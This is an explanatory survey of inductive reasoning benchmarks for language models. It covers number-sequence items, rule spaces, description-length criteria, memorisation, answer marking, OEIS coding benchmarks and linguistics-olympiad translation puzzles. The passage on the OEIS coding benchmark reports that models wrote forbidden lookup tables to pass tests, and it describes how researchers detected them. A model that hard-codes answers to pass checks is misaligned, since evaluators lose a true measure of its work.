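# Inductive reasoning benchmarks for language models: inferring rules from examples, in text and in visual puzzles

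## What a rule-inference test asks of a language model

Inductive reasoning benchmarks test whether a language model can infer a hidden rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. The examples can be numbers, sentences in an unfamiliar language, lists, strings of letters or coloured grids. Researchers use the scores to judge how far a model can generalise from a few cases, rather than how much text it was trained on.

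Each question in a rule-inference test is called an item. A very small item might consist of the numbers 1, 2, 4 and a blank for the next number. Two rules fit the numbers shown: doubling, which gives 8 next, and adding a step that grows by one each time (add 1, add 2, add 3), which gives 7.

The numbers 1, 2, 4 are the item's demonstrations, the examples that obey the hidden rule. Inferring "double each time" from them is induction, which means inferring a general rule from particular examples. Applying that rule to get 8 is deduction, here meaning the use of a rule already given or found. Induction is riskier. A correct deduction never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, a sound induction can do so, and one more true premise may overturn it. If the fourth term turns out to be 7, the doubling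 rule is wrong, even though it was a sensible conclusion from the first three terms.

Researchers use the terms "induction" and "deduction" loosely. Nous Research's *Deducing Rules from Examples* describes a text-only task in which the model works out that each number in 2, 6, 18, 54, 162 is three times the previous one, which is induction despite the title. Researchers also disagree somewhat about where induction ends. *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) calls it induction when a model turns a series into a formula and analogy when it supplies only the next term, but counts analogy as a special form of induction. Philosophers would probably accept this, since much of what they now call induction never arrives at a general law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

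### Why the examples never settle the rule

A fourth term would rule out at least one of the two answers to 1, 2, 4, but the underlying difficulty would remain. ThatsMaths' *What's the Next Number?* (2022) explains that the first few terms never determine a rule, and that it is easy to build one that fits them and then produces any number at all. For example, the doubling series has the formula 2^(n−1), where n is the position in the series. Adding 2(n−1)(n−2)(n−3) to that formula changes nothing at positions 1, 2 and 3, because one of the brackets is zero each time, but it adds 12 at position 4, so the new rule gives 1, 2, 4, 20. Replacing the 2 at the front of the added expression with another number gives a different fourth term, and extra brackets would keep more terms unchanged.

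That rule is contrived, but natural rules can also break the pattern their first terms suggest. If you join every pair of n points on a circle with a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same point inside, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 31 regions as n goes from 1 to 6.

A passage on a University at Buffalo web page gives a similar example, the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. Many people answer 8, since each term from the third on is the sum of the two before it (the Fibonacci sequence). But the answer is 7 if the rule is to take the largest prime no bigger than that sum, and 11 if the rule is to take the smallest prime no smaller than it. The passage's author concludes that such items test how well people find the patterns the question-setter liked.

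This is a little harsh, because both prime rules contain the Fibonacci rule and add something to it, so a preference for simpler rules (often measured by the length of a rule's description) picks out 8. Without some such preference, no finite set of examples would favour any continuation over any other. But simplicity does little to separate 8 from 7 after 1, 2, 4. It also depends on the vocabulary one starts with, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed with the invented word "grue". Roughly, a thing is grue if it is green and first observed before some date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen before the date is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colours for emeralds first seen later. Skillful Reasoning's *Goodman’s New Riddle of Induction* concludes that logical form alone cannot distinguish a reasonable generalisation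 from an unreasonable one.

Because several rules can fit the same examples, test designers limit the rule space, the set of rules the hidden one can come from. MITRE's *Inductive Reasoning Battery for a High Ability Population*, a test for people, gives its rule space in the instructions. Each series has eight numbers and follows one or more of three rules: add or subtract a constant of at most 20, add the two previous terms, or take the sum of the digits. For a series that starts 1, 2, 4, these rules exclude doubling, which would give 8, but allow "add the two previous terms, then add 1", which gives 7. A test-taker who knew the rule space could justify 7 over 8, but without it would have to guess which rule the setter preferred.

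The intended rule is the one the task's author had in mind. A shortcut rule is a different rule that also fits the demonstrations but relies on an accidental feature of them. Chen and colleagues list shortcut rules among the typical failures of language models and note that they usually fail on slightly varied cases.

### Four places to go wrong

To solve an item, a model must read the examples, infer the rule, read the new case and apply the rule. A wrong answer can come from an error at any of these steps. In one item adapted from Chen and colleagues, [1,2,3,4,5] becomes [5,2,3,4,1], [5,9] becomes [9,5] and [3,3,4] becomes [4,3,3]. The intended rule swaps the first and last elements, so the new list [7,2,6,8] should become [8,2,6,7].

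A model that drops a number while reading the demonstrations may never find a rule that fits them. One that settles on "reverse the list", which fits the two shorter demonstrations but not the longest, answers [8,6,2,7]. One that has the right rule but misreads the new list as [7,2,8,6] answers [6,2,8,7]. A model that gets everything right until it writes out the answer can still transpose the middle numbers, which also produces [8,6,2,7]. A marker who sees only that answer can't tell whether the model inferred the wrong rule or made a mistake writing out the right answer.

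Psychologists broke such items into steps this way in the 1970s. In Robert Sternberg's 1977 model of analogies such as "horse is to donkey as wolf is to ...", as described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the solver encodes the terms, infers a relation, maps it across, applies it and responds. For letter series, Kotovsky and Simon wrote a computer simulation with four routines: detect relations between letters, find the interval at which the pattern repeats, assemble a rule, and extrapolate. Holzman, Glaser and Pellegrino (1976), in *Process training derived from a computer simulation theory*, then taught only the first two routines to schoolchildren. The trained children cut their errors by 32%, compared with 13% for children who only took the test twice. But in a second experiment, fifth-graders who took four tests with no training improved by about as much, which makes it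 less clear that the training result shows the steps are real and separable.

Language models fail at several of these points. Chen and colleagues describe models that find the right rule but write it as code that will not run, and others that get each operation right but fail to chain them together. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) studies puzzles where a model sees a few language pairs and must transfer the pattern. It attributes some of the failures to the loss of small but necessary details when a rule is put into words. Models often scored lower when they repeatedly refined their own output than when they were simply asked the question.

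### Knowledge, memory and inference

A correct answer does not necessarily show that a model inferred the rule from the examples. A model can complete 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 with 8 because it knows the Fibonacci sequence, because it has seen this question with its answer, or because it worked out the rule from the five numbers. A rule-inference test is meant to measure only the last of these.

A model can remember a test item because of contamination, which means that the item or its answer was in the model's training data. Writing new items helps prevent this, but it does much less to stop a model from using what it already knows about the subject, as a recent experiment on languages shows. Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026) tried to isolate the inference step in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*. They showed models sentences in an unnamed language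 with translations and asked for one property of its grammar, such as whether numerals come before nouns. The models did not have to translate anything new.

Leaving out a language's name did little to hide which language it was. From 16 sentence pairs, the three models identified between 59% and 80% of the 195 languages. Given the language's name and no sentences, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 82.6% of the core questions correctly, and no set of sentences raised that by more than about a percentage point. The researchers also shuffled the pairs so that the translations no longer matched, which should prevent a model from inferring grammar from them. With up to 128 pairs, shuffling changed the accuracy of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, two models with downloadable weights, by at most 0.6 percentage points.

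Then they enciphered the sentences so that these two models could recognise almost none of the languages. With 128 pairs, the same shuffling now lowered Gemma 4's score by 5.3 points and Qwen3.6's by 6.1. So the models could make some use of the pairs, but had mostly not needed to with the plain text.

### Marking the answer

Chen and colleagues report that most benchmarks compare the model's answer with a key. The strictest method, exact match, accepts an answer only if it is identical to the key. If the key is [8,2,6,7], the answer [8,2,6] gets no credit. Exact match takes few resources and works well when the item asks for the next case, but it works badly when the item asks for the rule. For example, the formulas (−1)^n and cos(nπ) both describe the series −1, 1, −1, 1, but a literal comparison would reject one of them.

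Chen and colleagues suggest running the model's stated rule on each demonstration and scoring the share it reproduces. This deals with the two formulas but can't settle 1, 2, 4, where doubling and adding a growing step both score 100%. Human intelligence tests settle such cases by giving points for only one answer. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* gives the example of 2, 2, 4, 8, 32, where the accepted answer is 256 because each term from the third on is the product of the two before it.

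An exact-match score also depends on the answer key being correct. In one example, Nous Research translates "zop bik" as "blue sky" and "bik mur" as "clear sky", then states that adjectives come before nouns in this language. But "bik" means "sky", so the noun comes first in "bik mur". An answer that accounted for this would not match the key.

Even with a flawless answer key, a test needs discrimination, the power to give reliably different scores to models of different ability. It loses this power when models' scores bunch together near full marks (the ceiling) or near zero (the floor). Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working at length before answering, can score near the ceiling on older tests.

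### From army recruits to language models

The format is more than a century old. Recruits taking the US Army's Alpha examination in the First World War had to continue number series such as 3 4 5 6 7 8 and 18 14 17 13 16 12. ASVAB's *Army Alpha* lists the answers as 9, 10 for the first and 15, 11 for the second. For *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (1941), Thurstone and Thurstone gave eighth-grade children sixty tests, including one on letter series. In one practice item, the series is c a d a e a f a, and the next letter is g.

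Thurstone and Thurstone were looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well, and they reported an "inductive factor" behind tasks that require discovering a rule. The factor appeared in verbal, numerical and spatial material. No single test measured it as well as they wanted, so they recommended combining several. Repeated studies did not confirm a separate deductive factor, and they dropped it from their battery. These findings don't show that a language model that is good at number series will also be good at grids. Thurstone and Thurstone warned that what a test measures depends on who takes it. For example, a vocabulary test that measures verbal ability in schoolchildren might measure only speed in college graduates, who know all the words.

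Machine learning researchers were slow to test induction as an ability of its own. Before large language models, according to Chen and colleagues, they mostly treated it as a principle for designing networks or training data. Few-shot prompting changed this by giving a model worked examples of a task, then a new case to complete in the same way. Chen and colleagues trace this ability to induction heads, components of the network that find an earlier match for the current text and copy what followed. Copying is enough to continue c d c d c d, but it fails on c a d a e a f a, where the next letter should be g and the earlier a's are followed by d, e and f. However, some of the research they cite finds that these heads learn something more abstract.

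Their survey lists 17 benchmarks. The selection below shows how much the material and the required answer vary; the item counts are approximate.

| Material | Benchmark | What the model sees | What it must produce | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | CodeSeq | A number sequence | A general formula, as code | 200 |
| Lists | List Functions | Lists before and after a change | A new list after the same change | 1,200 |
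| Strings | InductionBench | Strings before and after a change | The rule | 1,000 |
| Words | Cryptography | English words and their encoded forms | A new word in the same code | 300 |
| Sums | Arithmetics | Additions in an unstated number base | A new sum in that base | 1,000 |
| Facts | DEER | Several facts | A rule that covers them | 200 |
| Grids | ARC | Grids before and after a change | A new grid after the same change | 400 |
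| Puzzles | RULEARN | Feedback on its own moves | The hidden rule | 300 |

Chen and colleagues decline to rank models across these tests because the benchmarks differ in the models tested and the procedures used. Their list omits translation puzzles from unfamiliar languages, which are now a separate family of tests.

Another growing group of benchmarks uses games. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) puts the hidden rule inside a text game and scores a model both on its description of the rule and on how efficiently it completes the game's tasks. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), the model chooses its own examples. It states a hypothesis, proposes a set of three items to test it, and repeats this until it is confident enough to guess the rule. In a similar game built around 1, 2, 4, a model could propose 1, 2, 4, 7 to find out whether that sequence fits the rule.

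## Making number-sequence items

In most number-sequence tests, the model sees only the terms that the test's author chose and cannot propose others to try out a hypothesis. The author therefore has to make sure that those terms point to one answer. Whether they do depends on which rules are allowed, how many terms are shown and what the model must produce.

### Choosing the rule space

The easiest way to get rules is to take them from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database that mathematicians have contributed to for decades. In January 2026 it held 391,710 entries, each with a sequence and its definition, according to *IntSeqBERT* (2026). But the entries have little in common except that somebody found them interesting, so a solver can't tell which rules to consider. *FACT* (Belcak, Schenker and colleagues, 2022) points out that a chemist might continue 1,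 1, 2, 3, 5 with 9 instead of 8. Those five numbers also count the possible alkanes (a family of simple hydrocarbons) with two to six carbon atoms, and there are nine alkanes with seven carbon atoms.

The alternative is to generate rules from a grammar, a set of building blocks and ways to combine them. The FACT grammar for polynomials starts from a variable and the digits 0 to 9 and allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and constant powers. Belcak and colleagues generated 500,000 sequences in each of several categories this way. They began with short formulas and gradually lengthened them, so that simple rules are common but complicated ones still occur. Every model they trained on the generated sequences predicted the next term less accurately for a test set of OEIS entries than for new generated sequences. Accuracy on one rule space may therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy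 on another.

A more recent generator, *Reasoning Core* (2025), uses a grammar to generate recursive formulas, which calculate each term from earlier ones. One of its items is −1, −1, −2, −6, −24, −120, −720, −5040, where each term after the first is its position, counting from 0, times the previous term. The prompt includes the number of earlier terms the formula uses, which narrows the set of possible rules.

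Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, listed their entire rule space. The rules are the 86 million valid programs of up to 13 symbols, written in a tiny programming language, that output a string of 0s and 1s. Because they had every program and gave shorter ones more weight, they could calculate the exact probability of each continuation after any set of examples.

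The best models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. But Ozelim and Zenil could also read the probabilities behind the answers for 46 model configurations, and for 45 of them the probabilities were further from the exact values than those of a predictor that always gives 0, 1 and "end" equal chances. The prompt never described the programming language or the preference for short programs, though, so predictions based on different but reasonable assumptions about programs would also do badly, as Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge. An author who wants to judge a model against a particular rule space should probably state it in the instructions, as MITRE does in its test for people.

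### How many terms to show

Even with a stated rule space, an item needs enough terms to pick out one rule. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 fits doubling, which gives 32 next, but it also fits the maximum number of regions made by joining points on a circle with chords, which gives 31. An author who had only doubling in mind would mark 31 wrong, even though it is consistent with the five terms shown.

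Some authors choose the number of terms by judgement. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) showed five terms because a cubic polynomial can fit any four, and six or more would have made their random series too obvious.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a stricter criterion from a test he co-designed in the 1990s. He calls an item "unquestionable" if no rival rule of about the same length fits the terms shown but continues them differently. The letters a, b, b, c, c fail this criterion because "write the nth letter n times" gives c next, while "write one a, then each letter twice" gives d. The item writer adds terms until no such rival fits.

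His new test, C-test ONE, applies this to rules written in English, such as "the first letter of the chemical symbol of each element", which gives H, H, L, B, B, C. A small language model, Qwen3-14B, measures the length of each rule in bits, with predictable wording taking fewer bits, and another model searches for rival rules that fit the same terms. Of 151 candidate sequences, 107 gave consistent terms, and the search found no serious rival for 71 of those, though some may have one. Qwen3-14B could continue 51 of the 71 when it had a suitable hint.

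An item's difficulty is the length in bits of a hint that works, plus a smaller amount for the computation needed to use it, for the hint that makes this total smallest. Hernández-Orallo gave the 51 items to twelve models, which had to give the next five terms correctly. Models solved items with higher difficulty less often (a rank correlation of −0.79). On the fitted curves, accuracy fell to one third at about 10 bits for OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, 105 bits for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 190 bits for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So an author can still write sequence items that are too hard for a strong model, and can estimate how hard they are before any model has solved them.

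### Counting the terms a numerical rule needs

For purely numerical rules, there is a formula for the number of terms. Ganeshan (2026), in *Where Induction Runs Out*, wrote a program that reads a sequence one term at a time and compares the number of bits needed to list the terms with the number needed to store a rule and its starting terms. The program adopts the rule once the second number is smaller.

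This is a form of two-part description length, which adds the bits needed to state the rule to the bits needed to correct whatever it gets wrong. Ganeshan only admits rules that reproduce every term, so the second part is always zero. In his encoding, a whole number k takes 2⌊log₂(k+1)⌋ + 1 bits, where the half-brackets mean rounding down, and a number that could be negative takes one more bit for its sign.

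The rules are recurrences, equations that link each term to the ones just before it. A recurrence has an order r, the number of earlier terms it uses, and a degree d, the highest power of the position n in its coefficients. The Fibonacci rule has order 2 and degree 0, and Ganeshan writes it as s(n) + s(n+1) − s(n+2) = 0. Storing it takes 22 bits: 3 for the order, 1 for the degree, 4 for each of the coefficients 1, 1 and −1, 2 for the starting term 0, and 4 for the starting term 1.

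In the same code, listing the first four Fibonacci numbers takes 19 bits and listing the first five takes 25, so the rule is the shorter description from the fifth term on. But the program does not use the rule until the seventh term, because it has to calculate the coefficients from the terms, and five terms give too few equations.

A recurrence of order r and degree d has (r+1)(d+1) unknown coefficients. Every run of r+1 neighbouring terms gives one equation, so n terms give n − r equations. Ganeshan requires s more equations than unknowns, with s set to 2, so that a rule can't fit merely because it has enough adjustable coefficients. This gives the number of terms needed:

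n = (r+1)(d+1) + s + r

For Fibonacci, this is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. The same formula gives the other values below.

| Rule | Order r | Degree d | Terms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Fibonacci | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Factorials (multiply by the position) | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Regions of a circle cut by chords | 5 | 0 | 13 |

The eight terms in the *Reasoning Core* example are enough by this standard, because the sequence follows the factorial rule with a negative start.

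Ganeshan tested the formula on 61 well-known sequences, of which 46 obey a recurrence of this kind. The formula predicted exactly when the program would find the rule for 41 of these and was one term out for the other five. Much of this accuracy is to be expected, because the program's requirement for spare equations largely determines when it finds the rule. The test also showed that description length never caused the delay, since in all 46 cases the rule was already the shorter description by the time the terms determined it. The formula assumes a solver that favours no rule in advance, whereas a person who knows the Fibonacci numbers will guess the rule well before the seventh term.

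In two comparisons, the program found the rule no sooner when the numbers were larger, even though larger numbers take more bits to list and a rule can therefore save space after fewer terms. Listing the first 34 factorials takes 3,519 bits, compared with 315 for the first 34 whole numbers, but the program finds both rules at the seventh term. To isolate the effect of size, Ganeshan multiplied the Fibonacci sequence by powers of ten, up to a trillion. Listing 34 terms then took 3,377 bits instead of 759. The rule grew in the same proportion, from 22 to 98 bits, because it has to include its own starting terms, and the program still found it at the seventh term. The program has to find the same three coefficients for 0, 10, 10, 20, 30 as for 0, 1, 1, 2, 3.

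Large numbers can still make an item harder for a language model, which has to do the arithmetic after finding the rule. The *Reasoning Core* generator filters out sequences whose terms grow too fast, so a wrong answer is more likely to reflect a wrong rule.

### When a simpler rule fits first

The formula gives the number of terms needed to find the intended rule, but a simpler rule may fit before then. Identifying doubling takes five terms, and the circle count matches doubling for exactly the first five. Ganeshan uses the term "deceptive prefix" for opening terms that fit a simpler rule than the one the whole sequence follows.

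He builds deceptive prefixes to order. Take the block 0101010 and repeat it:

0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...

The first seven terms alternate. Alternation is a recurrence of order 2, so seven terms are just enough for the program to adopt it. Under alternation, the eighth term should be 1, but it is 0, so the program drops the rule. The true rule, "repeat the term from seven places earlier", has order 7 and needs 8 + 2 + 7 = 17 terms, so the program has no rule from the eighth term to the sixteenth.

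If the item showed only the first seven terms, the answer key would be 0, so the most sensible answer, 1, would count as wrong. With 17 terms the item is fair. It is also harder than plain alternation, because a model that continues the first pattern it finds will fail.

Deceptive prefixes also occur by accident. Ganeshan generated 440 random repeating sequences of 0s and 1s, and in 21.8% of them the program adopted a rule it later had to replace. This never happened when the repeating block had four terms or fewer, but happened 45% of the time with blocks of twelve. He then ran the program on the first 30 terms of 20,000 OEIS sequences. It found a recurrence for 2,780 of them, and for 315 of those (11.3%) it had first adopted a different one.

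Another 1,887 OEIS sequences fitted a recurrence at first but fitted none as more terms were added. When Ganeshan reran these on every term in the database, only 29 turned out to have a recurrence that needed more terms, while 1,698 had none even with 40 terms or more. His abstract describes those 1,698 as nine in ten of the sequences that fit a recurrence on some prefix, but that leaves out the 2,780 that kept theirs. With those included, the share is a little over a third. This is still high enough to matter to anyone who makes items from randomly drawn OEIS entries, since the early terms of many entries will fit a simple rule that later terms break.

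### Asking for a term or a formula

Questions that ask for the next term are the easiest to mark, but they may be too easy to answer. Language models are trained to predict what comes next, and Tsui (2025) argues in *NumSeqBench* that a model could find the next term from a local pattern without grasping the rule. The benchmark's 2,121 questions therefore also ask for the term before the first one shown, or for one beyond the next term.

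Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 89.7%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o with 88.0%. Many models that did well on the next term did much worse on the other two questions. Tsui partly attributes this to training that only runs forwards. But calculating a distant term also takes more steps, so some of the drop may come from models that had the right rule but made errors in deduction. He tested the models in 2024, before reasoning models were available.

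Asking for the rule itself avoids this problem, but the wording of the question can imply that there is a rule when there isn't one. Ishikawa and colleagues asked five models to "explain the regularity" in 724 series, some of them random. All five correctly explained every arithmetic series and at least 95% of the geometric ones. On random series, where a model could succeed by replying that the numbers were random, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded 52% of the time, GPT-4.1 8% and Meta's Llama 3.3 never. The models mostly invented patterns that did not fit the numbers.

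The marking was not ideal, since o3 judged all the answers, including its own. A prompt that asks for the regularity in 54, 1, 78, 7, 49 also implies that one exists. Tsui's prompt allows the answer "null", but this doesn't always help. The smaller GPT-4o-mini answered 78.4% of his ordinary questions correctly but scored only 0.42 out of 1 for declining to answer when it should.

### Rules that models already know

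Ganeshan gave three language models a clearer way to decline and got a different result. He picked 60 OEIS sequences in three groups. For the easy group, his program found a recurrence and kept it. For the second, it found one only after discarding another. Sequences in the third group fitted a recurrence at first but later fitted none.

Ganeshan gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B the first 20 terms of every sequence. Each response had to include the next three terms, a formula (or a statement that the model had found none), a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and whether the model recognised the sequence. Each model received one request per sequence, and 12 of the 180 requests failed.

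On the sequences with no recurrence, the models usually declined to give a formula, and their average confidence was between 2.45 and 3.18. Before running the test, he had predicted that they would be confidently wrong on these sequences. He found more confident errors, meaning wrong terms given with a confidence of 4 or 5, on the easy sequences.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
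| No recurrence: gave no formula | 11 of 17 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 19 |
| No recurrence: confident errors | 2 of 17 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 19 |
| Easy: confident errors | 3 of 17 | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Easy and recognised: correct | 8 of 10 | 4 of 11 | 5 of 6 |
| Easy but not recognised: correct | 4 of 7 | 4 of 9 | 0 of 14 |

Ganeshan thinks the models were remembering easy sequences instead of working out their rules, and concludes that OEIS benchmarks substantially measure memorisation. Llama's results fit this explanation well, as it got none of the unfamiliar sequences right. Claude's fit it less well, and GPT-4o's do not fit it, since it did slightly better on sequences it did not recognise.

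Memory also explains the correct answers better than the confident errors. Llama made only one mistake on the easy sequences it labelled as familiar, so at least 12 of its 13 confident errors were on sequences it labelled as unfamiliar. Perhaps the easy sequences look regular, which makes a model confident whether or not it has found the rule.

This is a small study by one author, and some of its comparisons are fragile. For example, the finding that Claude made "more" confident errors on easy sequences rests on a count of three against two. The models' own reports of what they recognised may be unreliable, and Ganeshan says that he did not analyse the middle group as fully as the other two. A sequence can also have a rule without having a recurrence. The primes have no recurrence of this kind, but anyone who recognises them can continue them. All three models are also well behind the best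 ones of late 2026. The study gives good reason to ask models whether they recognise an item and to report accuracy separately for those they do, as Ganeshan recommends, but it is weak evidence about how much current models depend on recognition.

Other researchers have also found that models do better with familiar material. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) asked models for formulas that reproduce short sequences. Scores were much higher when the test included ordinary integer sequences than when it used only strings of 0s and 1s. The researchers suggest that the models had memorised formulas for the familiar sequences. On the binary strings, many models returned the string itself, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.042 out of 1.

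However, a short binary string may have no rule shorter than itself, so printing the string is a sensible answer. Hernández-Orallo similarly criticises SuperARC for not requiring its items to be unquestionable, which allows rival continuations. He also disagrees that prior knowledge spoils a test. In C-test ONE, a model may continue "William I, William II, Henry I" because it knows the kings of England, and the item is counted as easy. That is reasonable for a test of general ability, but a test meant to isolate induction needs unfamiliar sequences. One easy way to disguise a known sequence is to multiply it by a constant, which doesn't change the number of terms needed.

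### Asking for a program

A program is easier to mark than a formula because the marker can run it. *Code-driven Number Sequence Calculation* (2025), which introduced CodeSeq, also uses programming problems of this kind for training.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* (O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known OEIS coding benchmark. The model gets the name of a sequence and the comments from its OEIS entry, but none of its terms, and must write Python code that calculates any term within a few seconds. One example is the sequence of primes that have both a square and a different cube between them and the next prime. Because the model already has the rule and has to turn it into an efficient program, the benchmark mostly tests deduction and coding, though people often cite it alongside induction benchmarks.

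The benchmark has 1,000 sequences, half labeled "easy" in the OEIS and half labeled "hard". Each half contains 250 of the oldest entries and 250 recent ones. OpenAI's o1 models led in the first version, from November 2024. The revised version covers 21 models, including some later ones. The table shows results for the recent sequences with a four-second limit. A program counts as perfect if it got every tested term right.

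| Model | Reasoning model | Easy: perfect programs | Hard: perfect programs | Hard: flagged for lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 68.4% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 66.0% | 3.2% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 56.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 46.0% | 1.2% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | No | 28.8% | 1.2% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 23.2% | 0.4% | 66.7% |

Reasoning models did much better on the easy set, although the earliest, o1-preview, scored 47.2%, barely ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 46.0%. On the hard set, almost every model wrote few if any perfect programs, partly because of how difficult the sequences are. The older hard entries include Ramsey numbers, which mathematicians can calculate only for the smallest cases. Average scores, which give credit for each correct term, varied more between models, from about 6% to 32% on the recent hard sequences.

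Comparing old and recent sequences also gives some evidence about whether models rely on having seen a sequence before. On the easy set, GPT-4o wrote perfect programs for 48.8% of the old sequences but only 28.8% of the recent ones. The gap was smaller for o3, which scored 74.6% and 68.4%. GPT-4o may have relied more on having seen the old sequences, or the recent ones may just be harder to program. The recent set starts in July 2024, so new models may have been trained on some of it. O'Malley and colleagues suggest refreshing it every year or half-year, which is practical because the OEIS gains around 30 sequences a day.

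A lookup table is a program that contains the sequence's values instead of a method for calculating them. O'Malley and colleagues prohibited lookup tables in the prompt, but models still wrote them, more often for the hard sequences. The researchers used GPT-4o to detect them and gave any flagged program a score of zero. GPT-4o agreed with a human 86% of the time at first, and 95% of the time after it was given six labelled examples, so one judgment in twenty may still be wrong. The lookup-table rates of 2% or 3% for many models on the easy set could therefore be mostly detection errors, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate of 66.7% is too high for errors to explain most of it.

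An induction item has a simpler defence against programs that only look up terms in a table. If the author shows ten terms and tests the model's program on the next twenty, a table of the first ten will fail. A table can pass only if the model remembered the later terms or worked them out while answering, so unfamiliar sequences and test terms far along the sequence make tables much less useful.

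Newer OEIS benchmarks have models prove things about sequences rather than calculate them. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave models 492 open conjectures from the database, and the models resolved 147 on a budget of $50 per attempt. In *OEIS-Equiv* (2026), models must prove that a familiar program and an unfamiliar one compute the same sequence. They mostly fail, even when a short script of standard steps would be enough. Both benchmarks supply the sequences' definitions, so a model can do well without inferring a rule from terms.

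## Making translation items from unfamiliar or invented languages

Translation items come without definitions. The model sees sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and has to work out the vocabulary and grammar before it can translate anything new. Here is a small item in a language made up for this example:

| | Made-up language | English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pako moru tavi | The dog sees the bird. |
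| 2 | pako tavi moru | The bird sees the dog. |
| 3 | pako tavi selu | The child sees the dog. |
| 4 | nime tavi selu | The child hears the dog. |
| 5 | nimesa tavi moru | The bird heard the dog. |
| 6 | lurosa moru selu | The child followed the bird. |

The new sentence to translate is "The dog saw the child."

Sentences 2 and 3 differ by one word in each language, so *moru* means "bird" and *selu* means "child". Comparing 3 with 4 shows that *pako* is "sees" and *nime* is "hears", which leaves *tavi* for "dog". In sentence 1 the dog is the subject and comes last, so the word order is verb, object, subject. The ending *-sa* appears only in the two sentences about the past, and sentence 5 adds it to a verb that appears without it in sentence 4. "Saw" should therefore be *pakosa*, which is in none of the examples, and the translation is *pakosa selu tavi*. A model that keeps the English word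 order will write *tavi pakosa selu*, which gets no credit under exact match.

Most benchmarks of this kind use puzzles from linguistics olympiads, contests for school students. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, explain that every puzzle must be solvable without knowing a foreign language or advanced linguistics. But puzzle writers choose languages that teenagers are unlikely to know, and a language model may already know some of them because it was trained on far more text than a teenager has read.

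### Choosing a language

Rare natural languages have real grammars, with real irregularities, but information about them is usually public. All five languages in the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL) have English Wikipedia articles, and large collections of web text contain a little writing in two of them, Central Alaskan Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye. Even a language's name can help with a puzzle. One question involved the phrase *nkéli dnye*, "English language", and anyone who has seen the name Yélî Dnye can guess that *dnye* means "language". When Sánchez and colleagues removed names and background notes from the puzzles, the average score of seven models on the Yélî Dnye puzzle fell by 5.8 percentage points.

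Olympiads also publish their old puzzles with the answers, and some are in well-known languages. Majmudar and Filatova (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, found that OpenAI's o1 solved 19 UK olympiad puzzles perfectly, most of them in well-known languages such as Italian, Japanese and Finnish. They suspect that o1 used its knowledge of these languages. But only four of the 19 came from the two hardest levels, so o1 may have done well partly because the puzzles were easy.

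Established constructed languages such as Esperanto and Klingon have dictionaries, websites and fans who write in them, so models may have seen them in training. For *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected translated sentences in 21 constructed languages and tested how well 12 models could translate them. The ten models with downloadable weights did much better when a language had borrowed its vocabulary from natural languages. Translating into English, they averaged 35.2 on a measure of overlap with the correct translation, compared with 14.5 for languages with invented vocabulary. Borrowed words can be easy to recognize. For example, "all human beings" is *tote le esseres human* in Interlingua, but *kot ayik* in Kotava, which has an invented vocabulary.

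A language invented for a single test, with its own vocabulary, has no texts that a model could have read. The UK olympiad has used two such languages, Centauri and Arcturan. However, the test's author may make the language too regular. Goyal and Dan (2025) argue in *IOLBENCH* that artificial grammars are too clean to test how well a model copes with the exceptions and interacting rules of real languages. A model can also guess at an invented grammar from its knowledge of other languages. Many languages mark the past tense with an ending on the verb, so a model needs very little evidence to interpret *-sa*.

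Regular grammar doesn't always make an item easy for a model. Majmudar and Filatova report that on a UK puzzle in Afrihili, a constructed language with regular grammar and few texts, contestants averaged 89%, while o1 scored 48% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 31%.

The remaining option is obfuscation, which means rewriting an item's symbols so that a model can't recognise it, while keeping the solution steps the same. For a translation item, this involves respelling a real language, which hides the words but keeps the grammar. Names and useful loanwords may have to stay as they are. The English sentences also stay, and they might be enough for a model to recognise a puzzle it has seen before.

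### Taking the examples away

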